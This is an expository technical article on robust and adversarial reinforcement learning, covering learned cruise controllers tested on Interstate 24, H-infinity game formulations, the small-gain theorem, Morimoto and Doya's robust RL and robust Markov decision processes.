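# Robust and adversarial reinforcement learning when other systems' behaviour is uncertain

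## Controlling a system whose other parts are unknown

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts its behaviour to raise that score. Robust reinforcement learning aims to produce controllers that still work when the system differs from the one in training. Many of its methods are adversarial, meaning that the designer adds an opponent, either mathematical or a second learning program, designed to lower the controller's score. The controller learns to do as well as it can against this opponent. The idea comes from control engineering, where the unknowns were mostly physical, such as wind or a load of uncertain weight. Engineers now also apply it when the unknown part is another machine, program or person, which may respond to the controller's actions.

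### A cruise controller and its neighbours

In November 2022 a group of universities sent 100 partly automated cars into the morning traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville, to find out whether a few smoothly driven cars could damp the stop-and-go waves that form on crowded roads. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, describe the learned cruise controllers that they built for the test. Training took place in a one-lane simulation. At the front, a car replayed speeds from recordings of real driving on that highway. The automated car came next, and behind it 24 simulated human drivers, all of whom obeyed one formula, the Intelligent Driver Model. It sets a driver's acceleration to

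$$a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{4}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right]$$

where $a$ is the driver's maximum acceleration, $v$ the car's speed, $v_0$ the speed the driver would like, $s$ the gap to the car ahead and $s^*$ the gap the driver would like, which widens at higher speeds and when the car is closing in.

Early versions of the controller were penalized only for their own car's fuel use and harsh driving, and they crashed in simulation to avoid further penalties. Jang and colleagues then scored the fuel use of the whole line of cars and lengthened the training runs. The crashes stopped, and the line's simulated fuel economy improved by 20 to 23%. But the score now depended on how the 24 followers reacted, so the controller partly learned the formula that simulated their reactions. The car in front replayed a recording and could not react to the other cars.

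The cars behind the controlled car may not follow the formula used to simulate them. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers and found that all seven were string unstable, which means that a small change of speed grows as it passes down a line of such cars. In one test, seven identical cars followed a leader, and a slowdown of 6 mph at the front became one of 25 mph further back, at which point the last car's cruise control switched itself off. Jang and colleagues had also given their simulated drivers unstable settings, so the controller had already encountered growing waves. It had not encountered a follower with a sensing delay, or one whose system drops out partway through a manoeuvre or, as with one of the two manufacturers, does not operate below 25 mph.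 These differences from the formula are a difficulty for the designer even if the commercial systems drive well enough. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (2019), which reports the same instability in another test, cautions that human drivers may amplify disturbances as well.

*EnduRL* (Poudel, Li and Heaslip, 2023) tested how much such a difference matters. It first compared the formula with recordings from Interstate 24. With standard settings and some added randomness, 92% of the formula's accelerations were within half a metre per second squared of zero. On the real road 68% were, and the rest ranged up to three metres per second squared from zero. The study then disturbed simulated drivers with accelerations from that wider range and reran several earlier controllers on a ring road with 22 cars. One learned controller had calmed the ring's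 traffic in 74 seconds beside undisturbed formula drivers, faster than any other method that used a single car. Beside disturbed drivers it produced a flow of 1,060 vehicles an hour, which was better than the 986 with no automated cars but well below the 1,214 and 1,260 of two simple hand-written rules. When automated cars made up 60% of the traffic, and most of the controller's neighbours were therefore copies of itself, its flow fell to 280.

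Poudel and colleagues' proposed replacement has a related weakness. It relies on a classifier, trained on formula drivers, that predicts congestion from the motion of the cars ahead. On a road that narrows from eight lanes to two, the classifier became less accurate as the share of automated cars rose, because they do not move as formula drivers do. The shortest time to collision fell from 4.70 seconds to 1.55 as that share rose from 5% to 60%. These tests are probably harsher than real traffic, because the researchers sampled the strength of each disturbance uniformly from the whole range, while strong accelerations are much rarer than weak ones in their recordings.

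Learned policies do not always break in this way. *Temporal Transfer Learning for Traffic Optimization with Coarse-grained Advisory Autonomy* (2023) reports that learned speed advice stayed effective when the researchers randomized the drivers' parameters and made a few of them stop without warning. A mismatch can even help. In *Unified Automatic Control of Vehicular Systems with Reinforcement Learning* (2022), traffic flow through a highway bottleneck varied with the other cars' acceleration and braking settings, and generally improved when those cars drove aggressively. If a policy scores well with one model of the other drivers, the designer still cannot tell whether it will do worse, equally well or better with another.

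### Terms and objectives

Most of the theory starts from a Markov decision process (MDP), a model with states, actions, rewards, and probabilities of moving from one state to the next after each action. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. For the cruise controller, the state holds speeds and gaps, an action is an acceleration or a new cruise setting, and the reward is the score for each time step, mainly a penalty for fuel use and harsh driving. A policy is the controller's rule for choosing an action from what it observes. In practice the controller observes only part of the state, but most of the arguments below still hold.

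The nominal model is the designer's best single estimate of how the system behaves. On Interstate 24, it consisted of the recorded leader and the 24 formula drivers. A disturbance is any input that the controller does not choose. A counterpart is any other controller, agent or person whose actions affect the system, which includes every follower but not a gust of wind. The uncertainty set is the collection of models or disturbances that the designer wants protection against.

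Write $J(\pi,m)$ for the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect under model $m$, with later rewards discounted. Training on the nominal model alone maximizes $J$ for a single $m$. A designer who admits to several possible models has two natural objectives:

| Average objective | Max-min objective |
|---|---|
| $\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{m\sim P}\,[J(\pi,m)]$ | $\max_\pi \; \min_{m\in U} \; J(\pi,m)$ |
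| Choose the policy with the best mean result when models occur with probabilities $P$ | Choose the policy whose worst result over the uncertainty set $U$ is best |

Ordinary reinforcement learning for driving optimizes expected reward, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026). Domain randomization, which trains a policy across randomly drawn model parameters, still optimizes an average. The max-min objective replaces the random draw with an adversary that picks, from the set of possible models, the one on which the policy earns the least reward. Control engineers usually work with costs instead of rewards, so Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, write the problem as minimizing the largest cost, which is the same objective with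 the sign reversed.

The average and max-min objectives can favour different policies. Suppose a policy that follows closely earns 10 points beside a driver who brakes gently and 0 beside one who brakes hard, while a cautious policy earns 7 beside either. If nine drivers in ten brake gently, close following has the higher average, at 9 points. The max-min objective favours the cautious policy because its worst result is 7 rather than 0. This would be true even if hard braking happened once in a million drives, since the max-min objective doesn't take probabilities into account. But if the designer removes drivers who brake hard from the uncertainty set, the max-min objective favours close following.

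The three points that the cautious policy loses beside each gentle driver are an example of conservatism, which means giving up performance in conditions that do occur to protect it in conditions that may not. The highway project had a similar loss without using a worst-case method. In simulation, one of the controllers of Jang and colleagues improved fuel economy by up to 23% in traffic with a shock wave, but cut speeds by 27.5% on an open road. They therefore used it only below 60 mph and switched to a second controller above that. Switching works when the car can measure which condition it is in, and the problem is harder when it cannot.

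### Where an adversary can act

An adversary needs some part of the system to manipulate, and the choice of part determines what kind of protection the controller gets.

| Place | What the adversary changes | Example on the highway |
|---|---|---|
| External forces | A push on the system's motion | A gust of wind, or a slope missing from the model |
| The controller's own actions | The action that the machine carries out | The engine delivers less acceleration than the controller ordered |
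| Transition probabilities | The chance of each possible next state | Followers brake later than the nominal model predicts |
| Observations | The readings that reach the controller | A sensor reports too large a gap |
| Another agent's moves | The choices of a second decision-maker | A neighbour decides when to brake or cut in |

External forces are the classical case. Control theorists treat them as an H-infinity game and solve it for a bound on the effect of any disturbance. The second row covers a gap that simulations often ignore. Jang and colleagues, for example, assumed in one version of their controller that the car reaches the commanded acceleration instantly, which no real car does. When the adversary controls the transition probabilities, much of the theory lets it choose the worst ones separately at each state, an assumption called rectangularity. In adversarial training, the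 opponent is itself a learning program and may act in any of these places.

The review *Robust Reinforcement Learning* sorts the field in nearly the same way, into designs for transitions and rewards, disturbances, actions and observations. Schott and colleagues mainly distinguish between altered observations and altered dynamics. A false observation does not change the system's true state, so it does harm only if it changes the controller's decision, whereas altered dynamics affect the system directly. Attacks on observations are therefore a different problem from uncertainty about other systems, because they can occur even when every other system behaves exactly as the designer expected. They are relevant here because they show that a test can easily miss a policy's weaknesses if it does not search for them. Neural networks that handle ordinary inputs can fail on inputs that an attacker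 has altered slightly to make them fail.

Another agent's moves and the transition probabilities are closely related. Suppose a neighbour follows a fixed rule $\sigma$, which picks move $b$ in state $s$ with probability $\sigma(b\mid s)$. From the controller's side, the chance of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ is then

$$T_\sigma(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_b \sigma(b\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,b)$$

where $P$ gives the physics once both have moved. The neighbour has disappeared into the dynamics, and uncertainty about the neighbour has become uncertainty about $T$. This is what allows engineers to treat other drivers with tools made for wind and worn parts. It depends on $\sigma$ staying put. If the neighbour changes its rule after watching the controller, then $T$ depends on the controller's own policy, and the designer no longer faces one unknown MDP but a different one for each policy they might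 deploy.

### Four kinds of counterpart

Some other systems are unknown but fixed. The maker of a commercial cruise control, for example, keeps its code private, but the code does not change depending on who is driving ahead. Measurement can remove much of the uncertainty. Gunter and colleagues fitted a model with five parameters, including the sensing delay, to data from more than 1,200 miles of driving.

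Some of the other systems behave randomly, with probabilities that do not depend on the controller. *Multi-agent DRL-based Lane Change Decision Model for Cooperative Platooning in Mixed Traffic* (2026) gives each simulated driver a conservative, normal or aggressive profile at the start of every episode, on the grounds that treating all drivers as alike can misstate the benefits of automation. *Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning* (2021) generates the lead car's motion from a random process that fluctuates but tends to return to an average.

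An adaptive counterpart changes its behaviour in response to the controller, for its own ends and not to cause harm. For example, a commuter may notice that automated cars leave long gaps and start merging into them, or a rival manufacturer may retune its software after studying how those cars drive. A hostile counterpart also responds to the controller, but it aims to cause harm, as when a driver brakes to cause a collision.

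Worst-case methods describe the hostile driver correctly. Engineers often use them for fixed, random and adaptive counterparts as well, with some justification. If a policy earns at least 7 points under every behaviour in the uncertainty set, it does so whatever the motive behind the behaviour. The drawback with a fixed counterpart is that the policy guards against many models when only one is real. With a random counterpart, the method ignores what the designer knows about how often each behaviour occurs.

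Counterparts that adapt are harder to handle, because the uncertainty set has to include behaviour that does not exist yet. A set that covers everything drivers did last year may leave out what they will do once they are used to the new cars. The adversary's preferences also differ from those of the commuter, who wants to get to work and would rather not crash. A controller that prepares for the most damaging merge may therefore pass up arrangements that suit both drivers. Schott and colleagues allow for adaptation in their general statement of the problem, in which the distribution of conditions in deployment is unknown during training and may depend on the policy, whether or not anyone intends harm.

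### What each kind of evidence can establish

A proof guarantees its result only when its assumptions hold. Jang and colleagues note that the Intelligent Driver Model is mathematically free of collisions, but they still had to add safety measures to their simulator. A simulator that advances time in steps and mixes different vehicles can produce crashes that the model's continuous equations rule out.

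Simulation results hold for the situations in the test set. *Comparison of Deep Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2019) tested a learned cruise controller from starting conditions within its training range and found that it performed 5.8% worse than the optimum. It fell further short when a car cut in and the initial gap error was two to four times the largest in training. Designers can widen the test set. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) reports fuel savings above 15% on recordings with many stop-and-go waves, with one car in 25 automated. It also checked that the controllers tolerated lane changes and the loss of information about traffic further down the road. These checks are useful, but other drivers' habits are harder to vary than the road. According to *Artificial Intelligence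 for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, work on mixed traffic still concentrates on the controlled car and has done less to produce varied behaviour in the cars around it.

Physical trials include effects that nobody thought to model. Earlier simulations of a string-unstable cruise control had suggested that lines of up to 15 cars might still reduce some disturbances, but in the trial by Gunter and colleagues, which used a different make of car, a line of seven quadrupled one disturbance. Still, a trial covers only the conditions that arise during it, and road trials tend to cover few. *Traffic Flow Characteristics and Lane Use Strategies for Connected and Automated Vehicle* (2019) questions whether tests with a handful of cars generalize to whole traffic flows, and cites an estimate by Kalra and Paddock that showing that an automated driving system is safe would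 take billions of kilometres.

The Nashville trial was large by these standards, and its organizers reported smoother flow and lower energy use for all drivers, according to *Teaching Cars to Drive* (2025). The trial ran over five morning rush hours on two fixed routes and tested several controllers, not all of them learned (*Control of multi-agent systems*, 2023). An overall improvement would therefore not by itself show what the learned controllers contributed. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) puts the expected share of automated cars at 1 to 3%, with 30 to 100 human drivers around each, far below the 60% at which traffic on the simulated ring road of Poudel and colleagues nearly came to a standstill. A week also gave Nashville's commuters little time to learn how the new cars behave and start taking advantage of it.

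## Proofs from control theory that bound the effect of any disturbance

A proof, unlike a road trial, can cover behaviour that nobody has seen yet. The best-known proofs of this kind for controllers come from H-infinity control, which engineers developed from the early 1980s. The designer treats everything unknown as a disturbance, assumes only that its total energy is finite, and looks for a controller that keeps the penalty for poor performance small in proportion to that energy.

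### Why designing for average noise was not enough

*A General Introduction to Minimax (H∞-Optimal) Designs* (Başar and Bernhard, 2008) describes two approaches that dominated control theory in the 1960s and early 1970s. One allowed for small changes around the nominal model. The other treated unknown inputs as random noise with known statistics and minimized the average cost. This second approach is called linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) design because it assumes linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. Some researchers were already treating control as a game against the worst disturbance, but the mathematics of games that unfold over time was too new to give them general methods.

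If the controller can measure the whole state, the average-optimal rule tolerates large errors in the model. In continuous time, it keeps a system with one actuator stable even if the actuator delivers anywhere from half to many times the commanded force. But the controller usually has only noisy readings of part of the state and must estimate the rest. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that no amount of tolerance is guaranteed in that case.

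The proof is an example with two state variables and one noisy sensor. Let $q$ be the weight on state errors in the cost and $\sigma$ the strength of the noise that drives the system. The average-optimal loop becomes unstable once the actuator is stronger than the model assumes by the fraction

$$\frac{1}{\left(2+\sqrt{4+q}\right)\left(2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}\right)}$$

With $q=\sigma=1$ this is 5.6%, and with both at 10,000 it is about 0.01%. Engineers had often raised these two settings to make a design less sensitive to errors, but in this example raising them makes it more sensitive. A low average cost under the assumed noise therefore does not guarantee that the controller will still work if the model is slightly wrong.

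### The disturbance as an opponent

Let $x_t$ be the state at step $t$, written as a list of numbers. The controller chooses an action $u_t$, and a disturbance $w_t$ also moves the state:

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ are the nominal model. Each step costs $x_t^\top Qx_t+u_t^\top Ru_t$, where $Q$ and $R$ set the price of errors and of effort. For a system that starts at rest, the worst-case gain of a controller is

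$$\sup_{w\neq 0}\sqrt{\frac{\sum_t \left(x_t^\top Qx_t+u_t^\top Ru_t\right)}{\sum_t \|w_t\|^2}}$$

In *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) define the optimal level of protection as the smallest such ratio that any controller can achieve. Control theorists often write this level as $\gamma_\infty$.

Ratios are awkward to optimize directly. The designer instead picks a target $\gamma$ and checks whether the total cost can stay below $\gamma^2$ times the energy of the disturbance. This turns the problem into a game with the payoff

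$$\sum_t \left(x_t^\top Qx_t+u_t^\top Ru_t-\gamma^2\|w_t\|^2\right)$$

The controller minimizes the payoff and the disturbance maximizes it, with $\gamma^2$ subtracted for each unit of the disturbance's energy. If no disturbance can push the payoff above zero when the system starts from rest, the worst-case gain is at most $\gamma$. A smaller $\gamma$ penalizes the disturbance less, which makes it a stronger opponent. As $\gamma$ goes to infinity, the best disturbance shrinks to zero and the controller's best rule becomes the one that is optimal on average.

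To solve the game, suppose that the payoff still to come from state $x$, with both sides playing optimally, is $x^\top Px$ for some matrix $P$. Once the controller has acted, the next state will be $y+w$, where $y=Ax+Bu$. The opponent maximizes $(y+w)^\top P(y+w)-\gamma^2\|w\|^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w=(\gamma^2I-P)^{-1}P\,y$$

and a payoff of $y^\top My$, with $M=P+P(\gamma^2I-P)^{-1}P$. The controller, expecting this reply, minimizes $u^\top Ru+(Ax+Bu)^\top M(Ax+Bu)$. Its best action is

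$$u=-Kx,\qquad K=(R+B^\top MB)^{-1}B^\top MA$$

Substituting both moves back into the payoff gives the condition that $P$ has to satisfy:

$$P=Q+A^\top MA-A^\top MB(R+B^\top MB)^{-1}B^\top MA$$

This is the Riccati equation of the game. The average-optimal problem has the same equation with $P$ in place of $M$ on the right-hand side. Since $M$ is larger than $P$, the robust rule is an ordinary optimal rule that penalizes errors in the next state more heavily.

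In *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022) assume that some linear rule can stabilize the system and that any part of the state that could grow affects the cost. Under these assumptions, they state that a controller that keeps the payoff finite exists exactly when the Riccati equation has a solution with $0\preceq P\prec\gamma^2I$, meaning that every eigenvalue of $P$ is at least zero and less than $\gamma^2$. If an eigenvalue reached $\gamma^2$, an extra unit of disturbance in that direction would add at least as much future cost as the opponent's penalty for it, so the opponent could increase the disturbance without limit. A designer can find $\gamma_\infty$ by trying values of $\gamma$ and narrowing down the point below which no solution exists. When the controller has only noisy readings, as in Doyle's example,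 the design also needs a second Riccati equation for the estimator and a condition linking the two equations.

The same rule also solves a problem with no opponent, a risk-averse version of LQG design. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Cui, Başar and Jiang, 2022) uses this known equivalence. The noise is random again, but the designer scales the total cost by $1/(2\gamma^2)$ and minimizes the average of its exponential, so rare high-cost runs count for much more than low-cost ones. An engineer can therefore use the game without assuming that anything in the environment is hostile.

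### What the bound covers

With the controller following its rule, the Riccati solution gives an inequality that holds at every step and for every $w_t$:

$$x_t^\top Qx_t+u_t^\top Ru_t+x_{t+1}^\top Px_{t+1}-x_t^\top Px_t\le\gamma^2\|w_t\|^2$$

Adding it up over $T$ steps cancels the middle terms, which leaves

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left(x_t^\top Qx_t+u_t^\top Ru_t\right)\le\gamma^2\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|w_t\|^2+x_0^\top Px_0$$

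This argument holds whether $w$ comes from a gust or from the actions of a driver who has studied the controller for a year. The inequality still holds when a counterpart changes its rule in response to the controller's policy, even though that violates the assumption of a single fixed Markov decision process.

Because the bound covers any disturbance, it limits cost only in proportion to the disturbance's energy. A gust has limited energy, but a counterpart who reacts to the state may supply more as the state grows, and the inequality can still hold while both sides go to infinity. To rule this out, the designer also has to know something about how strongly the counterpart reacts.

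### An example with one state

Take a single error $x$, perhaps the difference between a car's gap and its target. Left alone, the error persists. The controller adds a correction $u$ and everything else adds $w$:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t+w_t,\qquad\text{cost}=x_t^2+u_t^2$$

All the matrices are now equal to 1, and the Riccati equation shrinks to $P=1+M/(1+M)$. For average-optimal control $M=P$, so $P^2=P+1$. The solution is $P=1.618$ and the rule is $u=-0.618x$. For the game, the solution is

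$$P=\frac12\left(1+\sqrt{1+\frac{4\gamma^2}{\gamma^2-1}}\right)$$

and the condition $P<\gamma^2$ holds only when $\gamma^2>2$. The best achievable gain is therefore $\sqrt2$, or 1.41. As $\gamma$ falls towards that limit, $M$ goes to infinity and the rule approaches $u=-x$, which cancels the whole error at each step.

For rules between these two, a long steady push in one direction does the most damage per unit of energy. This makes the gains easy to check, since the square of each gain equals the cost per step under a steady push of size 1.

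| Rule | Average cost per step, random noise of variance 1 | Cost per step, steady push of size 1 | Worst-case gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u=-0.618x$ (average-optimal) | 1.62 | 3.62 | 1.90 |
| $u=-0.758x$ (game with $\gamma=2$) | 1.67 | 2.74 | 1.66 |
| $u=-x$ (H-infinity-optimal) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.41 |

Random noise of variance 1 and a steady push of size 1 carry the same energy per step. Successive random pushes partly cancel, so a gentle correction is enough, but a steady push accumulates. Under a steady push, the error settles at 1.62 with the gentle rule and at 1 with the full correction, which is the H-infinity-optimal rule. Compared with the gentle rule, the H-infinity-optimal rule has a 24% higher average cost and a 26% lower worst-case gain. The middle rule achieves half of that reduction in gain with only a 3% increase in average cost, so in this system most of the increase comes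 from the second half of the reduction. Lee and colleagues prove bounds on the loss in average performance for linear systems in general.

### A counterpart in the loop

Now suppose another driver supplies part of the disturbance by reacting to the same error, so that $w=dx$ for some fixed number $d$. The driver damps the error if $d$ is negative and amplifies it if $d$ is positive. What values of $d$ can the controller tolerate?

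The small-gain theorem gives a condition under which a controlled system stays stable while its counterpart reacts to it. The theorem treats the counterpart as a box that receives the system's output and returns a disturbance. Suppose the system turns a disturbance of size 1 into an output of size at most $\gamma$, and the box turns an output of size 1 into a disturbance of size at most $\delta$. One trip round the loop then multiplies any signal by at most $\gamma\delta$. When $\gamma\delta<1$, signals shrink on each trip and the loop is stable. Cui and colleagues treat simulator errors in the same way. They model the real system as the nominal model plus an unknown box, and the controller keeps the system stable for every box with $\delta<1/\gamma$.

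The average-optimal rule has a gain of 1.90, so the system stays stable with any box whose gain is below 0.526. The output includes the controller's effort as well as the error, so it is $\sqrt{1+0.618^2}=1.176$ times as large as the error. A driver who returns $dx$ therefore has a gain of $|d|/1.176$, and the theorem guarantees stability for every $d$ between −0.618 and 0.618. But the error follows $x_{t+1}=(0.382+d)x_t$, which is stable for every $d$ between −1.38 and 0.618. The theorem covers the whole safe range for drivers who amplify the error (positive $d$), but less than half of it for drivers who damp the error (negative $d$).

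The theorem uses only the size of the counterpart's reaction, so it treats a driver who halves the error as just as dangerous as one who increases it by half. The game has this feature too, and at $\gamma=2$ the opponent's best play is $w=0.19x$, so the controller prepares for a counterpart who amplifies the error. Certifying stability for every $d$ between −0.9 and 0.9 requires a correction of more than $0.9x$ at each step, which raises the average cost from 1.62 to about 1.83. If the other driver only damps the error, with $d$ between −0.9 and 0, the original rule is already stable and the extra cost is unnecessary.

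The effect is easier to see in the costs with actual counterparts. The next table gives the average cost per step when the counterpart adds $dx$ and there is also random noise of variance 1.

| Counterpart's reaction $d$ | $u=-0.618x$ | $u=-x$ |
|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | 4.18 | unstable |
| −0.5 | 1.40 | 2.67 |
| 0 | 1.62 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 6.22 | 2.67 |
| 0.9 | unstable | 10.53 |

The H-infinity-optimal rule does much better than the average-optimal rule with an amplifying driver, and at $d=0.9$ it is the only one of the two that works. With a driver who helps, its cost function is nearly twice as high as the average-optimal rule's. At $d=-1.2$ it fails, because both parties correct the full error and overshoot by more each time. Each rule is stable over a range of $d$ that is 2 wide, but the H-infinity-optimal rule's range is shifted towards amplifiers, so it tolerates less overcorrection from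 helpers. Whether this makes it safer depends on whether the controller will work with amplifiers or with helpers who overcorrect.

The classical way to reduce such losses is to include more knowledge of the unknown part in the analysis. Suppose two neighbours each react only to their own gap. The small-gain test treats them as a single unknown, so it also covers the case, ruled out here, in which they react to each other's gaps. Structured-uncertainty analysis, or mu-analysis, keeps the unknown parts separate and searches for the smallest combination of the permitted form that would make the loop unstable. The review *Robust Reinforcement Learning* cites a 1982 paper by Doyle on the subject. Exact answers are hard to compute for large systems, so engineers work with upper and lower bounds.

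With one neighbour, as in the example, mu-analysis alone would not help, because it also measures the size of $d$ in both directions from zero. The designer has to move the centre of the uncertainty range. Writing $d=-0.382+e$ puts a mildly helpful driver into the nominal model, and the loop under the average-optimal rule becomes $x_{t+1}=ex_t$. The small-gain test now certifies every $e$ between −1 and 1, which is the full range for which the loop is stable. However, only a designer with reason to expect a helpful driver would choose this centre.

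The theorem allows the counterpart to be nonlinear, have a memory or learn from experience, as long as its gain always stays below the limit. An adaptive counterpart is therefore covered if nothing it might learn would make it react too strongly. An engineer could perhaps enforce such a limit in another machine's software, but there is no obvious way to establish it for commuters who are still learning how far they can exploit the controlled system. The argument also matters only where the controlled system's influence on others comes back to affect it. On a one-lane road, a follower's reactions never affect the car ahead, whereas on the ring road in the tests by Poudel and colleagues, every disturbance eventually comes back.

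### Learning to play the game

Solving the Riccati equation requires a model of the system. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, presented in 2000 and published in a journal version in 2005, Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya showed how to learn the solution by trial and error. They reasoned that model errors do not look like independent random noise, because they are strongly correlated over time, and that assuming the worst case avoids having to describe them statistically.

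The method works with rewards, so the signs are the reverse of those above. At each moment the learner receives $q=r(x,u)+\gamma^2\|w\|^2$, the ordinary reward plus a bonus for withstanding the disturbance. Three learned functions share the work. A critic estimates the value $V(x)$, the discounted total of future $q$. An actor supplies the control $u$, and a disturber supplies $w$. The learner then computes a prediction error

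$$\delta=q-\frac{1}{\tau}V+\dot V$$

where $\tau$ sets how far ahead rewards count. A positive $\delta$ means that things went better than the critic had estimated, and the critic adjusts its estimate accordingly. The actor and the disturber both add small random variations to their outputs. When a variation coincides with a positive error, the actor shifts towards it and the disturber shifts away. This version needs no model of the dynamics.

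A second version uses a model, which the learner can estimate, of how the two inputs enter the motion. If $\dot x=f(x)+g_w(x)w+g_u(x)u$ and effort costs $u^\top Ru$, the best action and the worst disturbance follow from the slope of the value function:

$$u=\tfrac12R^{-1}g_u^\top\nabla V,\qquad w=-\tfrac{1}{2\gamma^2}g_w^\top\nabla V$$

A test compared both versions with theory on a simulated pendulum, 1 metre long with a 1-kilogram weight, balanced close to upright, where its motion is almost linear. The learned value function converged to the Riccati solution, and the learned actor and disturber came close to the theoretical rules. The learner started from a controller that was already stable.

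Swinging the pendulum up from below is a nonlinear task. With the original weight, the second version of the robust controller, with $\gamma=0.22$, and an ordinary reinforcement learner both learned the task, and the ordinary learner needed fewer swings. When the experimenters tripled the weight and raised the friction coefficient from 0.01 to 0.3, the robust controller still succeeded and the ordinary one failed. During training, the disturber had only applied torques and had never changed the weight. But in the pendulum's equation of motion, a heavier weight mainly reduces the effect of the motor's torque. This reduction acts as a disturbance that depends on the controller's own action, much like the unknown box in the small-gain argument.

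In the doctoral thesis *Hierarchical Decomposition and Min-max Strategy for Fast and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Morimoto varied $\gamma$, which sets the penalty on the disturbance. Controllers trained at 1 kilogram could lift at most 1.76 kilograms with $\gamma=0.60$, 2.00 with $\gamma=0.50$ and 2.50 with $\gamma=0.40$. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which corresponds to an infinite $\gamma$, managed 1.70. The maximum weight therefore rose as $\gamma$ fell, as the linear theory would suggest. The model-free version was less successful, but it coped with 1.3 kilograms and a friction coefficient of 0.2 where its ordinary equivalent failed. When the actor and the disturber explored at once, it was hard to tell whose variation had caused a result, so Morimoto had to train them in turns, which does not always converge.

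The thesis also reports a harder task, in which a simulated robot with three links and two joints had to stand up. In the training conditions, the ordinary controller succeeded in 27 of 100 attempts and the robust one in 17. After a sixfold increase in friction at the hip, the ordinary controller succeeded in 11 and the robust one again in 17. The robust controller's disadvantage in the training conditions was thus larger than its advantage under higher friction. With 100 attempts each, the difference between 17 and 11 could easily be chance, so the evidence for a benefit is weak, although the robust controller's steadiness fits the pendulum results.

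### What approximation takes away

For a linear system the unknown in the game is one matrix, and the test $P\prec\gamma^2I$ shows whether the chosen protection is possible. For a nonlinear system the unknown is a function over the whole state space. It has to solve the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, which in Morimoto and Doya's discounted form is

$$\frac{1}{\tau}V(x)=\max_u\min_w\left[r(x,u)+\gamma^2\|w\|^2+\nabla V^\top f(x,u,w)\right]$$

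There is no general formula for the solution, and a solution may not exist. Morimoto and Doya note that no suitable policy exists if $\gamma$ is too small, but the learner has no simple test for this. When training fails, the cause may be poor learning or a target that no policy could meet.

A guarantee is still possible in principle, because the argument that added up the inequality over time works for any non-negative function that satisfies the inequality in every state and for every disturbance, even if the function is not optimal. An approximate value function usually satisfies it only roughly. If it fails by up to $\varepsilon$ at each step, the bound on the total cost over $T$ steps gains an extra term $\varepsilon T$, which grows for as long as the system runs. This weaker bound also requires knowing an $\varepsilon$ that holds in every state, including states the learner never visited,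 and a disturbance is likely to push the system into such states.

The learned disturber is another weak point. Lee and colleagues note that the worst disturbance has an exact formula in the linear game, unlike in most adversarial training in machine learning. A disturber trained by small adjustments may settle on a moderately harmful strategy and miss a far worse one. The controller is then robust to the disturber it trained against, but its learned value overstates how well it would do in the worst case.

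Discounting weakens the result even when the dynamics are linear. The Riccati solution that Morimoto and Doya recovered has an additional term, $P/\tau$, because later rewards count for less. The guarantee bounds discounted cost in terms of discounted disturbance energy, so a system can satisfy it while drifting slowly away from its target. For undiscounted linear problems, Zhang et al. and Cui et al. have since proved that learning from data can come close to the game's solution. Their proofs rely on the value function being quadratic and do not extend to neural networks.

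One compromise keeps the quadratic mathematics but applies it only near a planned motion. *Minimax Differential Dynamic Programming*, by Morimoto and Atkeson, does this for a simulated five-link walking robot. The method approximates the dynamics and the value function around a trajectory, solves the small game at each point along it, and then improves the trajectory. The controller used lower joint torques than a hand-tuned one. The hand-tuned controller was not an optimal design, so the comparison does not show how much of the reduction came from the opponent and how much from optimization. Any protection the calculation provides holds only near the planned walk, and a hard enough shove would push the robot out of that region.

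## Proofs for Markov decision processes with uncertain transitions

H-infinity design gives exact answers for linear systems and mostly approximate ones for nonlinear systems. If a system has a limited number of states, the designer can instead list the probability of every move from one state to the next, without assuming linearity. For the cruise controller, this would mean sorting speeds and gaps into bands. A robust Markov decision process (robust MDP) applies the max-min objective when the designer knows only that these probabilities lie in some uncertainty set.

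*Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Ou and Bi, 2024) traces the idea of Markov decision processes with uncertain transitions to the 1970s. The modern theory comes from two independent works, *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002; journal version 2005) and *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005).

### The robust Bellman equation

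Let $V(s)$ be the largest discounted reward that the controller can expect from state $s$ onwards, and let $\lambda<1$ be the discount factor. In an ordinary MDP, $V$ satisfies the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state equal to the reward for the best action plus the discounted average value of the next state. The robust version replaces the average with the lowest average that the adversary can produce:

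$$V(s)=\max_a\left[r(s,a)+\lambda\min_{p\in U(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')\right]$$

Here $U(s,a)$ is the set of possible next-state probabilities after action $a$ in state $s$.

Iyengar derives the equation from a policy's worst-case reward, which is a minimum over all the adversary's choices from the first step to the last. Later choices cannot change a reward the controller has already received. If the current choice also does not restrict later ones, the minimization splits into a minimum over the current step and a separate minimum over everything after it. Repeating the split at each step gives the equation. The condition that choices do not restrict one another is called rectangularity, and the equation gives the true worst case only when rectangularity holds.

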